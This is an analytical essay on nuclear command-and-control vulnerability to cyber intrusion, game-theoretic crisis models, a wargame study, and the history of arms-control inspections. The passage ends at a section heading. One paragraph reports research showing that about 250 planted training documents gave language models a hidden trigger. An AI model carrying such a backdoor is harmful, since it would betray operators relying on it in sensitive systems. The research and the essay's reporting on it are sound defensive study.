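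In a crisis, a state with secret access to its rival's nuclear command and control knows that the rival's weapons may not fire, so it sees no need to back down. The rival still trusts its weapons and also stands firm. Both act sensibly given what they believe. The state with access could correct the rival's misunderstanding only by revealing that access, which would give up its advantage.

Allies make the problem worse. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a country under another's nuclear protection may take risks that it would avoid if it knew the protection had failed. Yet a protector that discovers a flaw in its system has good reason not to tell its allies, because they might lose confidence in the guarantee or a spy in one of their ministries might pass the news on.

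The danger of war is greatest if the victim does not notice the intrusion. If it finds the intrusion but cannot remove it, it may compromise because it knows its position is weak, or it may hurry to use its weapons while they still work. If it removes the intrusion, the two sides agree again about the balance of power, but the victim has learned that its opponent was trying to disarm it. A state that wrongly believes an intruder has broken into its system may also give in to a bluff.

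The argument assumes that nuclear forces were transparent to begin with. This was largely true of missiles and bombers, but rivals could never see whether a launch order would reach those weapons. Even before computers became important, each side had to take the other's command system partly on trust. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend more transparency, but the examination this requires could expose flaws.

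### A game of chicken with a hidden advantage

Game theorists often model a nuclear crisis as chicken, where each player wants the other to give way but both lose heavily if neither does. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, adds a cyber capability that one or both players may have and that acts before a missile is launched.

A simple version with invented payoffs shows how the hidden capability changes the game. If states A and B both back down, each scores 0. If only one backs down, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both stand firm, they go to war and each loses 10.

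Chicken has equilibria in which one particular side always backs down, and another in which both sides stand firm with the same probability, p. In that equilibrium, standing firm and backing down are worth the same on average. Standing firm is worth (1 − p) − 10p and backing down is worth −p, so p is 0.1. Each side therefore stands firm one time in ten, and one crisis in a hundred ends in war because both stand firm.

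Suppose A secretly gains the ability to disable B's launch system, which reduces A's loss in a war from 10 to 0.5 while B's loss stays at 10. A is now better off standing firm whatever B does. B suspects nothing and still stands firm one time in ten, so one crisis in ten ends in war.

| Invented case | A stands firm | B stands firm | Crises ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can disable the other, and both know it | 10% | 10% | 1% |
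| A can disable B, and B does not suspect it | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A can disable B, and B knows but cannot repair the flaw | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A cannot disable B, but B believes it can and A knows this | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both have the ability, and chance decides who uses it first | 19% | 19% | 3.6% |

A would tell B about the ability if B could do nothing about it, because B would then always back down and A would score 1 every time. But if B can repair the flaw, telling B returns the game to its original form, in which A averages −0.1. If A keeps quiet, it averages 0.85 and accepts a one-in-ten chance of war.

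B can avoid war without being certain that A has the ability. Once B thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that A has it, B's best choice is to back down every time. But then A can win by standing firm, even without the ability. Gartzke and Lindsay expect vulnerable states to underestimate the danger, which would make real crises more like the second row of the table.

Soper (2019) solves a fuller model in *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* and finds a similar pattern. If only one player has strong cyber capabilities and both know it, the imbalance is stabilising. If they are unsure about each other's capabilities, the same imbalance can stabilise or destabilise, depending on what they believed beforehand. If both are strong, conflict becomes more likely whatever they know, because a war looks less damaging to each side when it has an even chance of disabling the other first (last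 row of the table).

The third row assumes a nearly perfect attack. One surviving submarine could raise A's expected loss well above 0.5, and B might then still hope that A would give way. The second row depends less on this assumption. When A expects to lose 10, B's behaviour makes standing firm and giving way equally good for A, so any secret ability that reduces the expected loss is enough to make A stand firm.

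### What the betrayal of Canopy Wing revealed

Canopy Wing was a secret American programme against Soviet military command. An East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents about it, allegedly from a NATO source. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the documents covered blocking communications just before an attack, destroying command centres with precision weapons, short-circuiting equipment with microscopic carbon fibres, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines.

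Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the programme was meant to support a first strike. Cutting Soviet links for a few hours would have achieved little by itself. The Soviets would have expected an attack, restored the links and fixed whatever had made them vulnerable, so the United States could have used its methods only once. This interpretation is plausible, but the details of the programme are still sketchy.

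The leak would have done the most damage to the methods closest to a modern cyber attack. Officers who learn that an enemy can imitate a commander's voice can easily start requiring a code. Adding backup channels to counter jamming is harder. A bunker within reach of a precision weapon remains vulnerable even after its occupants learn about the weapon, unless they move.

The leak also revealed American plans. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) quotes a Warsaw Pact recollection that the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Such news would have added to the fears that drew governments towards predelegation and automation.

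States can sometimes reveal part of a secret. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, Washington found ways to let Moscow know that it could sink missile submarines, hit mobile missiles and carry out some kinds of electronic warfare, without revealing the details these abilities depended on. This is much harder with a single software flaw, because the secret may consist only of the flaw's existence and location.

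### How 115 teams used a secret weapon

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame to study how people behave when they have a cyber weapon against an opponent's NC3, or know that the opponent has one against theirs. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts.

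Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. Teams chose from 16 actions and wrote down their plans, but did not play against a live opponent.

The researchers randomly assigned each team an "exploit" (a way into the neighbour's NC3), a vulnerability in its own NC3, both, or neither. The briefing sheets described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words. An attack using either had a high probability of success and would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

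| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Cyber attack on NC3, second crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | A little over 30% of teams without an exploit added one to their plans | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | (as above) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. Fear of losing control of their weapons did not push teams into striking first. Of the players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent said in the first crisis that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. One player explained that the team doubted whether its deterrent was real.

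The teams with exploits took greater risks. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce attacks. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four left it out. Players trusted the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability, although the descriptions of both were equally uncertain. Some teams without an exploit centred their plans on one. Many players thought a cyber attack on NC3 was less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

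The most important result for human control is that many teams with a vulnerability tried to protect their ability to retaliate through predelegation or automation. One planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons in response to either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and to tell the neighbour about this policy. Under that plan, a computer intrusion could have started a nuclear war. Another team wanted to move its NC3 to "an autonomous level". Schneider and colleagues support this finding with quotations from team plans but do not report what share of teams did this, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the results they counted.

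The nuclear-use figures are also uncertain, because only nine of the 97 teams that played the second crisis used nuclear weapons. The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. It could work that well only against a highly centralised system with few backups. The players also knew that any disaster would be imaginary.

Teams with a vulnerability had read about it on their briefing sheets, so the game does not test the most dangerous case in Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, in which the victim does not know it is vulnerable. These teams' restraint fits the theory that a state which knows it is weak will be more willing to compromise. The behaviour of the teams with exploits fits the other half of the theory, that secret access makes a state bolder. In a real crisis, a state with such access might act boldly against one that is unaware of its weakness.

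### Spying that looks like an attack

James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has warned that a state may mistake spying on its command networks for preparation to attack them. Lindsay calls this problem the "cybersecurity dilemma". Spies and saboteurs enter a network by similar methods, and a program that only copies files may later download something destructive. Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. The intruder may even have a peaceful purpose, such as confirming that a rival's deterrent works, but the victim cannot tell. For the same reason, governments would find it hard to check pledges not to interfere with each other's command networks.

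An inspector's visit is less ambiguous in that the host has agreed to it and can watch. But an inspector who wanted to know whether a program could launch weapons without human consent would look for much the same things as a spy, including a map of the network, its software versions, its rules for accepting or rejecting data, and perhaps a chance to connect a measuring device. The host cannot take that knowledge back. The device might also contain something the inspector didn't know about, just as American intelligence reportedly hid listening equipment in the UN's monitoring system in Iraq.

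Even an inspection that both governments intended as reassurance could leave the host suspicious long afterward, because large computer systems develop faults all the time. If a warning display failed a week after the visit, the host would have to ask whether the visitors had caused it. In a crisis, it might not have time to find out, and the earlier inspection could become a cause for alarm.

### Suppliers who are already inside

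Lindsay cautions that breaking into NC3 remotely would be extremely difficult. An attacker would need lengthy reconnaissance, detailed knowledge of unusual equipment, rehearsals, and an understanding of how staff would react to failures. Stuxnet took years, even though its target was a fuel plant rather than a working nuclear deterrent. Lindsay thinks that only a few states could attempt such an operation, mainly nuclear powers with other forces to fall back on. He lists 21 ways in which cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation and calls all of them very unlikely. He considers the cyber commitment problem the most dangerous, because even clear-thinking leaders could fall into it.

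This caution makes a wholly remote attack less worrying, but it makes people with legitimate access more valuable to an attacker. Security researchers think Stuxnet reached the isolated network at Natanz through contractors and removable drives. Suppliers are also outsiders with legitimate access, and Lindsay writes that a state has to monitor the whole process of developing, testing and buying NC3 equipment, as well as the finished system.

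A buyer cannot easily examine every circuit on a finished chip, and commercial software usually includes code that the seller did not write. The problem continues during maintenance, because someone has to keep changing the system after it has passed its tests. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" entered the commands for them, and some lacked the expertise to judge what the commands did. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, and ProPublica did not show that any of the engineers had caused harm.

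The same month, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter networks at several American agencies. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. The Department of Energy, its parent department, said the attack had affected very few of its systems. No public evidence connects either incident to NC3, but both show how a commercial supplier's staff or mistakes can expose sensitive government systems.

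AI models are especially hard to check because even their developers cannot fully explain how they work. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for national security work. There is no public evidence that these contracts covered launch decisions. That October, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents in a language model's training data could give it a hidden trigger. The number was roughly the same for models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. A useful trigger in a warning system would be much harder to plant. Still, a state that adopts a model trained on internet text relies on material written by people it cannot vet.

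Suppliers can also disagree openly with the state. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute was about permitted uses, not hidden flaws, but it shows that a government may treat dependence on a supplier as a danger even when the supplier is domestic and open about its conditions.

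### Whether secrecy leaves flaws unfixed

Governments can limit what a supplier could give away by telling it only about its own component. But an engineer who does not know what a component connects to cannot warn that the connection is unsafe. Cryptographers, by contrast, usually publish a cipher's method so that outsiders can look for mistakes, and keep only the key secret. NC3 officials can rarely do this, because an outsider who finds a flaw may not report it, and a repair could take years.

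Insiders have found serious problems without outside help. Gartzke and Lindsay cite a declassified official history, which reports that a US Air Force group called the warning and communications systems "fragile" in 1979. Two years later, a Pentagon report concluded that the United States could not guarantee that its leaders would survive or stay connected to the forces. The public summary of a 2015 audit still acknowledged known gaps. This record suggests that secrecy does not stop officials from finding flaws, though it cannot show how many they missed. Secrecy may do more to slow repairs, because legislators cannot press anyone to fix a flaw they do not know about.

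A state may also leave a flaw unfixed on purpose. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* presents two game-theoretic models in which a state that discovers a software flaw must either tell the vendor or keep the flaw to use against rivals. In both models, at least one state has an incentive to prepare to attack instead of securing its own systems. This matters for NC3 only where rivals use the same components. They share few when their equipment is old and specially built, but could share many more if they adopt commercial chips and software.

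Schneider and colleagues recommend designing NC3 with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker could never be confident of disabling it. This would also make each secret less valuable, so a state might be more willing to let a trusted outsider look for flaws. But every additional route adds more software and suppliers to check.

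## The trade-off between proving compliance and exposing targets

A state that lets inspectors near its nuclear forces has to show them enough to keep its rival from suspecting cheating, but not so much that the rival could use what it learns to attack. Coe and Vaynman traced this problem through the UN inspections in Iraq and built a formal model of it to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their arms. Two states that both build weapons could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to build them. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they fail to agree, because a state can prove that it is not arming by allowing inspections, so the model focuses on why states refuse to allow them.

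### The players, their choices and two conditions

In the model, state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm, bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence. In each round, A either makes an offer or takes a costly step such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest in new weapons. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case A learns of the new weapons at once. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B is open to monitoring.

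If state B lets in inspectors from state A, A may do better and B worse in a later war or arms race, because the inspectors may have found weak points, recruited sources or located targets. Earlier theories of arms control mostly left out this effect.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

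A deal has to make B prefer honesty to secret arming, which happens when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states together save by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse, G is what B gains from having the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and δ is the weight the states give to the next round. The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is B's temptation to cheat. If satellites and spies make τ high enough, the states can agree without any inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

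If satellites and spies are not enough, B has to open up, and the deal must also satisfy

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what A could get from a conflict after monitoring B at level τ. N is what B could get from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and C is what B could expect without a deal if its attempt to arm failed. The right side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and in future. It must be large enough to give A as much as it could win by exploiting what it has learned, and B as much as it could win by expelling the inspectors and arming. W(τ) rises with τ, until the total is too small to satisfy both.

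The first condition sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum. An open deal, meaning one with inspections or other cooperation, is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections gave away nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In the appendix, which extends the model to two states that both arm and inspect each other, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

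The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon, because inspectors have to look harder for one that is small, quickly built or similar to civilian equipment. It also depends on what other secrets are kept in the same place. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, provided extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman suggest that access to those bases could have given the United States targeting information. A nuclear command centre is an extreme case, because almost everything inside is a secret of this kind.

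### An invented comparison of launchers and a command centre

A simplified, single-round version with invented figures shows how the two conditions work. Suppose B gains 20 from a violation that nobody detects and loses 30 if A catches it. B will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent, the point at which its expected loss (0.4 × 30) equals its expected gain (0.6 × 20). Suppose also that the deal is worth 50 to A, while an attack on B would be worth 30 without knowledge from inspections. A will keep the deal as long as that knowledge adds no more than 20 to the value of attacking.

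| Invented level of access | Launchers: chance of detection | Launchers: value added to an attack | Command centre: chance of detection | Command centre: value added to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 25% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Short visits to named sites | 60% | 5 | 5% | 15 |
| Free movement and staff interviews | 80% | 25 | 20% | 40 |
| Full examination, including software and network plans | 95% | 35 | 70% | 80 |

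For launchers, short visits satisfy both sides. Satellites detect too little, and A would learn too much from the two more intrusive levels of monitoring. No level satisfies both sides for the command centre, because the only one that detects enough violations adds 80 to the value of an attack, four times what B can safely allow.

Higher stakes could change these results. If B's penalty for getting caught were 60 instead of 30, satellites alone would be just enough for the launcher deal. The penalty would have to rise to 380 for short visits to the command centre to be sufficient. The deal would have to be worth 110 to A, more than twice the original figure, for a full examination to be safe. Real governments can't measure these quantities so neatly, but the example shows why adding a few more visits would not make an agreement on command systems workable.

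### How well the theory fits the record

Besides Iraq, Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one.

The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription could fill an army quickly. Inspections could have checked such limits, as Allied officials had done in Germany after the First World War, but Britain feared what inspectors would find. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. British officials also worried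 that France, if it learned of this weakness, would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A nuclear state might similarly hide a flaw in its command system from the allies it protects.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they wanted Soviet visitors in their own plants either. In 1972 the two countries agreed to SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range missile forces. It required no inspections because satellites had improved. It limited silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count, but not the missiles themselves.

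Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The states also had other reasons to arm, so not all of this spending can be attributed to fear of inspection.

The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest, because researchers have to infer from documents how dangerous a government thought inspections were, and governments did not always mean what they said. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse. Similarly, Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that hawkish governments sometimes propose talks on terms they know the other side will reject, so that legislators will pay for new weapons.

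Other analysts think political will matters more than monitoring. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it. The Cuban missile crisis convinced Cold War leaders that failure to agree might be catastrophic, and he thinks nothing comparable has persuaded today's leaders. They also worry that seeming eager will invite the other side to demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. Perkovich stresses that domestic politics punish compromise and that nuclear rivalries now involve three or more states instead of two.

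Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is so damaging only because monitoring is dangerous. If monitoring were harmless, a government could accept whatever level its most suspicious politicians demanded. This is a good answer to politicians who object to weak verification, but it is less convincing against Weisiger's argument, because a government that sees little benefit in a deal, or hopes to get better terms by waiting, may refuse even harmless inspections. The model largely excludes such haggling because A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in each round.

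The model also assumes that both states know how much an inspection would give away. Senior American officials dealing with Iraq did not know this. A state hosting an inspection of its nuclear command system may not know either, because it cannot list its own software flaws. A cautious host would probably assume the worst and allow even less access than the model predicts.

Improvements in analysis make the risk even harder to estimate. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a state has to consider both what a rival could infer from inspection data today and what it could infer from the stored data with future AI systems. He is writing about limits on AI training, but the point applies strongly to command equipment that may stay in service for decades.

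An agreement probably needs both political will and monitoring. Even governments that badly want one have to find a safe way to check compliance, which would be unusually difficult for a command system.

### Telling uses apart and keeping secrets apart

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to explain which technologies make the problem worst. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what a technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between uses. The second, integration, is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. The more widely it has spread, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

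They apply the two variables to 24 technologies. Because some changed over time, this gives 29 cases, which fall into four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few barriers to agreement | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: limits without inspections, or with restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" |

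In the dead zone, inspectors have to look closely to verify compliance, but a close look exposes too much. Of the five technologies there, only biological weapons are covered by a treaty, which has serious verification problems. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military capabilities.

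This work also complicates Coe and Vaynman's account of SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe argue that in 1964 Soviet missiles and space rockets looked alike and used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known pads. Better satellites and more recognisable missiles may both have helped, but the two changes came too close together to tell which mattered more.

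Vaynman and Volpe did not study software components or communications systems, so applying their variables to NC3 goes beyond what they tested. Almost everything in NC3 is military, so inspectors would have to distinguish software that informs a launch decision from software that makes one. The two are very hard to tell apart because they can run on the same computer, engineers write them with the same tools, and changing a permission might turn one into the other in minutes.

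The second variable, integration, is harder to apply. Older NC3 equipment is specially built and has few other uses, much like nuclear material. Vaynman and Volpe would therefore expect states to accept intrusive inspections of it, yet no nuclear state has opened its command system to them. This is probably because integration reflects how many other secrets an inspection might expose more than how damaging the central secret is. Inspecting a uranium plant reveals little about a country's armed forces, while inspecting a warning centre might reveal how to stop the whole arsenal from responding.

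As states adopt commercial chips, cloud services and AI models, NC3 software will have more in common with the software used in the rest of the armed forces and the economy. That would move it towards the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up. They suggest limiting behaviour where states cannot limit the technology. Perkovich similarly thinks that nobody can verify limits on cyber weapons aimed at command systems, and that states can at most agree on which targets to leave alone and how to use such weapons responsibly.

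### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere from far away, but could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to Daley, the two sides disagreed mainly about visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

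Invented figures can illustrate how much the four extra visits might have helped. Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one, three visits would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 55 per cent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 6 and 14 per cent. Scientists could estimate such probabilities, but each government had to judge what probability was high enough.

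Soviet negotiators objected to even a handful of compulsory inspections, saying they would amount to espionage. Washington understood this worry. Coe and Vaynman cite a secret American paper from 1963 which noted that access to Soviet territory might reveal more about targets and so improve the ability to carry out a counterforce strike.

The two governments agreed that year to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other disagreements, including over how inspections would work, stood in the way of a complete ban. Daley cites the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who argues that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Opponents of a ban could correctly point out that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion, while ignoring how difficult it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Critics of an agreement on launch software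 could make a similar argument about hypothetical hidden code.

### What the missile treaties opened

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", which would have let inspectors into almost any missile-related facility.

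American officials then considered that Soviet inspectors with the same right might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. Officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would apparently have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on inspections altogether, and the United States eventually withdrew its demand.

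The most difficult problem was at a single Soviet factory, where the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages and left in closed canisters. Opening every canister would have revealed secrets about the permitted missile. American engineers proposed a scanner at the factory exit that could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the second stage through the canister. Both sides knew that some violations might escape it. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed.

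Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspections of conventional forces would let foreigners "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. The political leadership overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that much of the resistance to inspections had been an attempt to hide inadequacies.

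Coe and Vaynman treat the INF Treaty as a case in which the trade-off became mild and a deal followed. But Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement, which may have made his government more willing to call inspections harmless. Even with that political will, the governments were still arguing about verification less than a month before the signing, when they had settled almost everything else.

The INF Treaty also reduced a threat to Soviet command without opening any part of the command system to inspection. According to the appendix, the American Pershing II could reach the leadership in Moscow so quickly that it undermined early warning. The treaty eliminated the missile, and inspectors could confirm this at bases and factories. Agreements on visible weapons can sometimes protect command systems that neither side would let the other examine.

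The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

| Treaty | In force | Inspections each side could make |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | Five types, including up to 20 short-notice visits a year, later 15 and then 10, and a permanent watch at one factory; all ended in 2001 |
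| START | 1994–2009 | Twelve types, including up to 10 warhead counts a year, and a permanent watch at some missile factories |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Up to 18 a year: 10 "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons and 8 "Type Two" visits to places such as storage and repair sites |

On a New START visit to a missile base, the host told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host took it apart far enough to show them the front section, with each warhead covered so that they could count the shapes without seeing the design underneath. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to check any object the host said was not nuclear. Under the earlier START treaty, American inspectors complained that some Russian covers made the count uncertain.

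START and New START gave inspectors the right to examine what the treaties limited, which was missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads. Neither treaty limited command posts, warning computers or launch procedures, so inspectors had no right to examine them. This was reasonable for the treaties' purposes, since a missile counts against the limit whoever or whatever can launch it. But a promise to keep humans in control would concern the command posts, computers and procedures that inspectors never saw.

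Within their limits, the inspections worked well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START systems, though a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. Russia later developed a missile that INF banned, but the United States detected it, years after INF inspections had ended. Baker also observes that each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one. For instance, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

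### Russia's suspension and the bombers

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it unfairly difficult for its own inspectors to reach the United States. In January 2023 Washington declared that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

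President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said the West was trying to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia while asking to visit its nuclear sites. He accused Western countries of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and called it absurd to admit American inspectors to such places. He also wanted any future arrangement to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped inspections and data exchanges.

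The complaint about the bases is a clear example of the transparency-security trade-off. Ukrainian drones had reached the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, so Russia's concern for its bombers was genuine. But by then no American inspector had been to a Russian base for almost three years, and Engels was a well-known airfield that satellites could photograph. The demand about Britain and France was unrelated to what inspectors might see. Putin's reasons fit Weisiger's argument at least as well as they fit the trade-off, since he announced the suspension during a war in which he wanted the United States to stop helping Ukraine.

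On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled close to them in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Some commentators claimed that New START had forced Russia to park its bombers in the open, where satellites could count them.

The treaty's text does not support this. Article X prohibits concealment that prevents the other side's satellites from checking compliance, but it exempts "environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms", and those arms include bombers. The United States kept its B-2 bombers in hangars throughout the treaty. Many of the aircraft that Ukraine attacked were Tu-22M3 bombers, which were also standing in the open even though New START did not cover them.

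The claim may have come from older or narrower rules. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side could ask the other up to seven times a year to move the bombers at one base into the open for several hours. New START dropped that requirement. It required states to leave bombers they were scrapping in view for a time, so that satellites could confirm their destruction, but this did not apply to bombers in service. The United States also learned from the treaty's data exchanges how many bombers Russia kept at each base. No public evidence shows that Ukraine used this information, and because of the suspension it was more than two years old. Russia had its own reasons for parking its bombers outside, probably including the cost of large hangars.

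In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The United States and Russia had gone further than any other states in opening their nuclear forces to each other, but neither now had the right to count missiles on the other's territory. If strong verification systems grow out of weaker ones, as Baker's history suggests, talks about command systems would now have very little to build on.

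## When states let outsiders near, and what secrecy costs

The missile inspections that ended with New START never covered command posts or warning computers. But a few times, governments have deliberately shown outsiders part of how they control nuclear weapons. The United States let the Soviet Union know about the locks on its warheads, invited Russian officers to watch its missile-warning data, and paid to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. Each time, one side withheld the information an attacker would most want.

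### Telling Moscow about the locks

President Kennedy decided in June 1962 to fit permissive links, a type of lock, to all the American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO, including those assigned to allied forces. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), was secret. But his officials had good reason to let Moscow know about the locks. An unauthorised Soviet launch would kill as many Americans as an authorised one, so the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union fitted them too.

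In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American scientists reportedly also explained the idea to Soviet colleagues in private, though the public record of those conversations is limited. The Americans shared the locks' purpose and basic principle but kept secret the codes, the circuits and how engineers built the locks into warheads.

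Sharing the idea carried very little risk. A thief who knows that a lock takes a six-digit code and allows ten tries still has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. The Soviet Union did fit its own locks, but nobody has shown that it did so because of what the Americans said, and Soviet leaders already had reasons to keep tight control of warheads. Washington asked for nothing in return and could not check what Moscow did with the idea.

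American officials later applied much the same rule to other countries. David Sanger and William Broad described it in a November 2007 New York Times article, which the U.S. Department of Defense reprinted in a news digest. Officials told the two reporters that the United States had shared ideas about weapon safeguards but not the technology. From the early 1970s, American scientists listened to French colleagues describe their warhead designs and said only whether the French were on the right track. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia each declassified some warhead information so that they could work together on safety. In the early 1990s, however, the Clinton administration refused to give China the locks themselves, because experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American warheads worked.

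Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought such refusals made the world more dangerous, and said the United States should help any country that acquired nuclear weapons prevent their unauthorised use. His argument is a strong reason to share the idea of a lock but a weaker reason to share the hardware, because a rival could take the device apart and look for ways around it.

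### Russian officers in Colorado

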